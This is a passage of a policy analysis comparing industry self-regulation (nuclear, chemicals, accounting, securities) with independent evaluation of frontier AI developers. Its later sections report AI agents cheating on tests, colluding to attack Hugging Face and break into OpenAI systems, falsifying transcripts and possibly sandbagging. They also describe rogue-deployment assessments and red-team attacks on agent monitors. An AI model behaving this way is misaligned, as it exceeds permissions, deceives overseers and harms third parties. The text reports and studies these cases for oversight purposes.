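- **An exemption for sharing warnings.** A US law of 2015 protected companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged information about cyber threats. A similar law could cover AI incidents and dangerous capabilities.
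- **A supervised agreement.** The Defense Production Act has given companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

Only the third comes close to covering a joint slowdown. It would also make the companies answer to government officials, who would have to approve the agreement and watch how the companies carried it out. Government supervision has protected self-regulators before. In 1975, the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix its members' commissions because a federal agency had power over those rates. The planned standards authority may therefore have given up legal protection as well as a means of enforcement by going ahead without federal oversight.

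### Speed, expertise and the companies that stay away

Supporters of self-regulation can point to the companies' expertise. Their staff understand how a training run can go wrong, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic found serious faults in each other's models within weeks. Companies can also revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step but thought it left questions unanswered.

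Industry bodies have a mixed record on speed. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls about three months after the signing, which is quick compared with legislation, and the federal plan for a standards body stalled altogether. But the Forum took 20 months from its founding to reach an information-sharing agreement that its members had good reason to want. Letting outsiders inspect those members is harder and could take longer.

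The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them, and even honest experts may write standards around their own methods. OpenAI may have designed its grading software around its own methods in this way, and the software marked some of Claude's reasonable answers as failures. An official standard could similarly fail a newcomer whose method is different but equally safe.

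Incumbents may also do this deliberately. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The founders of an AI standards authority could similarly require audits that smaller competitors cannot afford. A high threshold for what counts as a frontier model would exempt most small companies, but a developer just below it could still be taking serious risks.

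A more basic objection is that the rules are voluntary. In May 2026, the White House was considering government oversight of testing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough, according to Stan. Voluntary rules can still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised an audit will find it embarrassing not to hold one. But a company is most likely to abandon a voluntary rule when keeping it would hurt its business most, for instance when a rival is about to release a better model.

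Companies can also decline to join, and membership of the three arrangements varies a good deal:

| Company | Member of the Forum | Reported founder of the standards authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

The Forum hopes to fill some of these gaps, and plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Warnings about jailbreaks would be easiest to share, because a company can use them without accepting any obligation. It would be much harder to persuade Chinese developers to accept inspections by a body their American competitors founded, especially when some of those competitors were using the Forum to detect Chinese distillation.

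Companies that stay out of an agreement weaken some rules more than others. The public is safer if the six signatories test their models properly, even if DeepSeek does not. But if the signatories agree to slow down, companies outside the agreement can catch up, and the closer they get, the more reason the signatories will have to abandon the agreement.

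## What happened when other industries monitored themselves?

American nuclear operators, chemical makers, accountants and stockbrokers have tried to police themselves, usually after a disaster or scandal damaged the whole industry. Jennifer Nash studied codes of environmental practice and found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The four industries gave their monitors very different powers.

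| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they can see | Who learns the result | What a bad result costs | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Plants, records, staff and simulated emergencies | The utility, its peers and an insurer; government inspectors may read the reports | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | A regulator that can shut the plant |
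| Chemicals: Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company assesses itself | Whatever the company examines | The trade association | Embarrassment and offers of help | Pollution laws, but nobody to enforce the industry's code |
| Accounting: peer review before 2002 | Another audit firm | A sample of audits, and the firm's quality controls | Clients and the public | Lost clients | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), at a distance |
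| Accounting: public board since 2002 | The board's own inspectors | Audits and quality controls | The public, in part | Fines or a ban on auditing listed companies | The SEC |
| Securities: Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | FINRA's own examiners | Records and testimony | The public, once FINRA takes disciplinary action | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The SEC |

### Nuclear power: secret grades and a regulator in the background

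In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others. A 1975 law also required every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeded the private insurance. But an owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor, and this joint liability did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

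The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO has about 375 staff. Around a third of its technical staff are on loan, mostly from utilities, for 18 to 24 months. It expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for shorter assignments in 2025. An inspector may therefore spend most of the year at another plant, doing the same job they inspect.

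INPO teams evaluate each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews have usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch operators respond to simulated emergencies and, when possible, observe refuelling and start-ups. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 against standards that are often stricter than the law requires, and tells the utility's chief executive the result in person. Between visits, it analyses data from every plant and focuses most on those whose performance seems most likely to decline.

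Members must not pass INPO's reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. However, Rees described closed meetings at which INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives how every plant had scored, so the head of a badly run utility had to face other executives whose businesses depended on its improvement. A poor evaluation can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the utilities have told INPO to give its reports to an insurer they jointly own.

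If a member still doesn't respond, INPO can approach the company's board or suspend its membership, but only the NRC can close the plant. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it and, if the utility doesn't, makes sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

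Claims Journal (2010) credited INPO's success to the chief executives and the private reviews rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. Rees gave more weight to the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two explanations are compatible, since peer pressure is harder for a plant to ignore when its peers can call in a regulator with the power to shut it down.

### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

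In the year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010, according to Claims Journal, they had spent three years running more than 90 per cent of the time. INPO also reports far fewer unplanned shutdowns, more reliable safety systems and fewer plants with low scores.

Operating time is an imperfect measure of safety, because a reactor can run without interruption while a hidden fault gets worse. INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from other changes after 1979, including the NRC's own rules, because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and there are no non-members to compare. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative said the utilities' teams deserved most of the credit.

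In 2002, a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed the limits of the whole system. Leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. Passing on such experience had been one of INPO's main jobs for more than 20 years.

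INPO's secrecy can also keep people living near a plant from learning of a warning that its operators have received. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the NRC had dropped about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the utilities in private. One concerned faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The dropped notices were a small share of the total, since the NRC issued about 90 a year. INPO's officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities less candid and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum.

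The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised in all eight areas it examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

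In 1982, the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work, although GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announced changes that reduce its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, partly because plants were performing better. Good results from self-regulation can therefore weaken the case for the public inspections that help make it work.

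### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's mistakes also hurt careful companies.

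Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices in total. The codes required companies to run certain kinds of programme but did not set how much pollution they had to cut. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

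King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic-release reports that factories above a certain size must file with the federal government. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level. This let them compare a large plant with a small one, or a maker of industrial gases with a maker of synthetic fibres.

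Firms that joined tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. After the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, but members' rate rose by only about 2. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than similar firms.

That last difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But this test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The results are good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that membership slowed it. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their releases more accurately, in which case they would have had fewer easy improvements to make.

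The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members improve more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to companies that had not joined. If so, the programme did some good, though not in the way its founders intended.

They also explain why a careless company might want to join. Membership made companies look alike from outside, and after an accident a poor performer could say that it had followed accepted practice. The industry had set out to protect its reputation, which a trade association can do through publicity as well as by cutting pollution. A fishing community, by contrast, can't restore its stock through publicity. A safety body funded by AI developers could also be tempted to rely on publicity instead of improving safety.

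The programme had aims besides reducing pollution, and it may have done better at those. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that Responsible Care made accidents at members' plants much less likely. Accidents injure a company's own workers and damage its equipment, so it has good reason to use advice on preventing them, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm other people. Voluntary cooperation among AI developers might likewise work better against the theft of their models than against risks that fall mainly on the public.

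The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors. King and Lenox had seen a move in that direction as hopeful, but their data end in 1996, so their results apply only to the earlier program, which had no outside checks.

### Accounting: audit firms reviewed one another

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. From the late 1970s, American audit firms also checked each other. A firm chose and paid another firm, usually every three years, to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. The reviewer then gave a clean, modified or adverse opinion that clients could read.

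Peer review among accounting firms lost its credibility after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean peer review. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and oversees its work.

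Twenty years later, the head of the SEC said that relationships in the old system had been "too clubby" and that firms' inspections of one another had missed serious shortcomings, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Twenty Years After SOX Was Signed Into Law*. In the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, Senator Paul Sarbanes, one of the law's two sponsors, said that the new board had significantly improved auditing and that most of the profession agreed. Both men had reasons to defend the reform, and research on the old reviews is more divided.

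Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after modified or adverse ones. They concluded that the reviews gave clients credible information. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* instead measured the quality of the audits by, for example, how often companies later had to correct their accounts. It found that people could use the public board's reports to tell good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that they could use peer reviews to do so.

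Both results can be right. Clients may have believed the peer reviews, or expected investors to believe them, even if the reviews were a poor guide to quality. In that case the reviews gave firms an incentive to get a good opinion, which is not quite the same as an incentive to do good audits.

LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it* (2016) reports that an audit firm's peer reviewer was more likely to give an unfavourable opinion if the two competed directly. The reviewer may have been more rigorous, or it may have wanted the other firm's clients. But audit firms also changed reviewers strategically, and the AI companies that signed the White House accord could do the same with their outside auditors.

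Public inspection by the board was more independent than peer review but gave the public less information. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients did not see the board's reports as a valuable signal of audit quality. The board publishes faults that it finds in particular audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. According to Lennox and Pittman, clients had learned from peer reviews mainly through the kind of information that the board does not disclose. Lennox also told CFO, a business magazine, that peer reviews had given an overall verdict on a firm, which the board's reports did not.

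### Securities: self-regulation with the force of law

FINRA is funded by the brokers it regulates, but it has far more power over them than a trade association normally has. Most brokers must join, and FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. It can demand records and testimony, and it can bar anyone who refuses from working in the industry. It also runs a free public database where investors can look up a broker's disciplinary history.

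The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had most of the same legal powers but was slow to use them against influential members. Dealers on Nasdaq quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense.

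The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had not enforced its rules adequately and that dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD had to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and give the public more say in its governance. The evidence had been visible in market prices, but outside researchers had to draw attention to it and a public authority had to make the NASD change.

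Public supervision can fail too. The SEC's staff had suspected since the 1990s that Allen Stanford was running a fraud. A 2009 review by FINRA, the NASD's successor, found that at least five sources had given the NASD credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 that Stanford's bank might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Neither regulator stopped the scheme until 2009, by which time investors had put billions of dollars into it.

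*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public records to track advisers after misconduct. About 7 per cent of all advisers had a misconduct record. Around half of those whose misconduct came to light lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. This suggests that FINRA leaves too many repeat offenders in the business, though nobody knows how a government agency would have done with the same firms. Outsiders can at least study the question using FINRA's records, which they cannot do with INPO's.

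### What separated the stronger cases from the weaker ones

Responsible Care differs most clearly from the rest in that it had neither inspectors nor a real penalty, and its members did no better than other companies at cutting pollution. INPO and FINRA both send inspectors whom the company did not choose, and both can turn to a government body that can put a member out of business. King and Lenox proposed a similar explanation, suggesting that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in protecting it.

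The accounting case suggests that inspection and publicity are not enough if a firm can pick its own inspector. Publicity also does not clearly distinguish the successes from the failures, since peer reviews of auditors were public and INPO's scores are secret. INPO's secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it is tolerable only because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes the results. Without the NRC, the public would have had to take the industry's word that the worst plants were improving.

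Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, because the industries differed in many ways at once. INPO had expert inspectors, a strong regulator, few members and a mutual insurer, and any of these might explain its results. The measures of success (reactor operating time, toxic releases, changes in audit quality and repeated misconduct) also cannot be put on a single scale. Only the chemical study compared members with non-members, and companies chose whether to join. Sarbanes-Oxley changed who inspected auditors, but it also changed much else about corporate accounting. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on the effect of who selects and pays the auditor.

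Like the nuclear utilities, AI developers are few, and a disaster at one can harm the others. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission saw the same similarity between offshore drilling and nuclear power, since the drilling industry's reputation could "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But oil and nuclear companies both need government permission to operate, which officials can withdraw.

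Nuclear utilities also competed with one another much less than AI developers do. When they founded INPO, most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so a utility was unlikely to lose customers by letting in an engineer on loan from another, whereas an engineer from a rival AI developer might learn how to build a better product. The planned AI standards authority would therefore need more permanent staff than INPO, and stricter rules on what they could do after leaving. Without government oversight, it would also have peer pressure like INPO's but no regulator to back it up.

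## What can independent evaluators see from outside and from inside a company?

An INPO team that visits a nuclear plant can watch the operators at work and read the plant's records, because every utility has agreed to let it in. Independent evaluators of AI models have no such right. Each company decides what access to give them, and in 2026 that ranged from using the product any customer could buy to working in the company's office.

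### Testing what anyone can buy

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

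Anyone with a customer's account can run tests like these, and the companies have no say in what the tester publishes. The results let readers compare models directly, but they reveal much less about the companies. Google, for example, made both a fairly well-behaved model and the worst one. A low score is also hard to interpret from outside. Training may have made the model more honest in general, or may only have taught it not to cheat in situations that look like a test.

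Tests of this kind may also become less informative as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research and concluded that these skills were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Outsiders can also use figures that companies publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, put that figure into several standard economic models (Kwa 2026). In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But he had to assume that the code was as good as before and no more verbose, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

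### Testing a model before its release

Some companies let evaluators test a model before customers get it, while the company can still hold it back or add safeguards. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way in 2026.

METR published its summary of the Sol test on 26 June. About two weeks later, Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face alongside the unreleased model. A test timed to a product launch doesn't cover a model that a company only uses or tests internally. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing models just before their public release is not enough, because they can be dangerous before then.

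The value of an early test also depends on what the company shares along with the model. A low score on a dangerous skill is reassuring only if the model was trying, and a tester with black-box access has little way of knowing whether it was. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it could use AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR reported that this exposed many cases of cheating and helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose.

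OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The checklist could only help if OpenAI answered it honestly.

### Reading the company's own documents

METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, shows how much its access varied in 2026, even at the same company. The table leaves out a joint assessment of four companies.

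| Published in 2026 | Company | What METR did | What it had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Anthropic | Reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material |
| 26 March | Anthropic | Attacked systems that monitor internal agents | Three weeks' work by one person |
| 8 May | Anthropic | Reviewed the February risk report on automated research | Non-public material |
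| 26 June | OpenAI | Tested GPT-5.6 Sol | The model before release |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Investigated the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site and over a thousand transcripts |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Tested Claude Opus 5.5 | The model before release |
| 20 October | Anthropic | Reviewed the August risk report on misalignment | One internal document |
| 22 October | OpenAI | Attacked the system that monitors internal agents | Three weeks' work by two people, one from Redwood Research |
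| 5 November | Anthropic | Assessed how far AI speeds up research, and reviewed the August report on that subject | Internal data and about 15 interviews |

A reviewer with internal documents can judge whether a company's safety argument is sound, which no test of the model can do. In its March review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's original sabotage report and then a revised version that Anthropic had sent it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI models automating research. METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions of the review and explained how they differed.

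The October review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument, but they have to trust the company's facts and may not notice what it left out.

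### Four companies in one assessment

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether the agents these companies used internally could start a rogue deployment and keep running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process and its weaknesses in unusual detail.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval.

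METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, each of which required a different kind of access. Testing a model shows what harm it could do, its reasoning may show whether it would try, and only the company knows which safeguards it would face. METR found small rogue deployments plausible, but not ones that would be very hard to shut down, and it expected the second conclusion to weaken substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

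A company could leave the pilot at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public. If a fifth company had joined, disliked the findings and left, readers would have seen the same report on four companies. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the option to leave unannounced makes the report weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, since the companies with the worst results would have had the most reason to leave.

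METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may have made it easier for them to take part, but a developer reading the report could not learn which rival was taking the greatest risks.

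### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, to investigate. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July but concentrated on the last week. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned.

METR established how many agents took part and why. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help other agents cheat on their tests, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own log, which did not record the agents' reasoning.

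Three people could not read all this material in six days, so OpenAI let them use its models at unusually high volume to analyse it. They therefore relied on the company under investigation for both the tool and the evidence. They warned that their automated classifier was especially poor at telling two kinds of cheating apart, and that their reconstruction of the timing of events might contain errors.

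The records were not entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Evaluators who read a company's logs need some assurance that the agents have not edited them.

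The investigation also had a narrow scope. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI conducted its own inquiry. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication or check its claims. They said that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

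Evaluators have also tested the companies' own monitors from inside. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. A company's documents can show that it has a monitoring system, but someone has to try to get past it to find out whether it works.

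### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

All these evaluators left when they had finished, and a company can prepare for a short visit. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

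Amodei presented these embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development, because companies and governments would need a way to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require those rivals to take it too.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture was already the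 largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, which raises a question about its independence. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their conclusions with as much evidence as they could share. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

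METR's six-member team could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic had no veto over their publications, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). These terms were clearly better than those of the misalignment review that METR published five days later, which had started under the old arrangement. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

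### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

If AI models are making AI research much faster, the most capable models could become more dangerous before people have worked out how to control them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of how much AI has sped up research at any company.

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the new terms, so the assessment is an incomplete guide to what embedded evaluators can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, although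 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. METR had more access in this respect in the four-company pilot, where it tested internal models directly.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

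| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

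The main analysis's confidence interval starts at 1.5, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range shows how much the estimate also depends on choices such as what to assume about the difficulty of the tests. METR saw two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

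Access to internal data affected this result. In a commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably think progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date can be well before the public hears of the model, and it matters more for the speed of research.

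METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI's contribution would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

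The interviews and internal surveys were useful but inconclusive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for computing power to run it, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

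### Where METR and Anthropic differed

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, partly because its models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

METR read the private version of the same report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also thought the overall figure could plausibly be above two. Using Anthropic's private data, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

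The disagreement was numerically small, but it concerned a threshold that Anthropic's own safety policy sets as an early warning for the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

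Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also agreed that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on this, so METR could not have settled it just by getting fuller access to them.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

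According to Mowshowitz, the redacted parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can do little to check what is perhaps the most alarming finding in the assessment, that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit because the secrets that explain why its research is going faster could help a rival speed up its own. Publishing only an inspector's conclusion can keep rivals from learning about one another's capabilities, but this conclusion was about capability. OpenAI and Google now know roughly how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and METR has published no equivalent assessment of either of them.

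### Have other companies followed?

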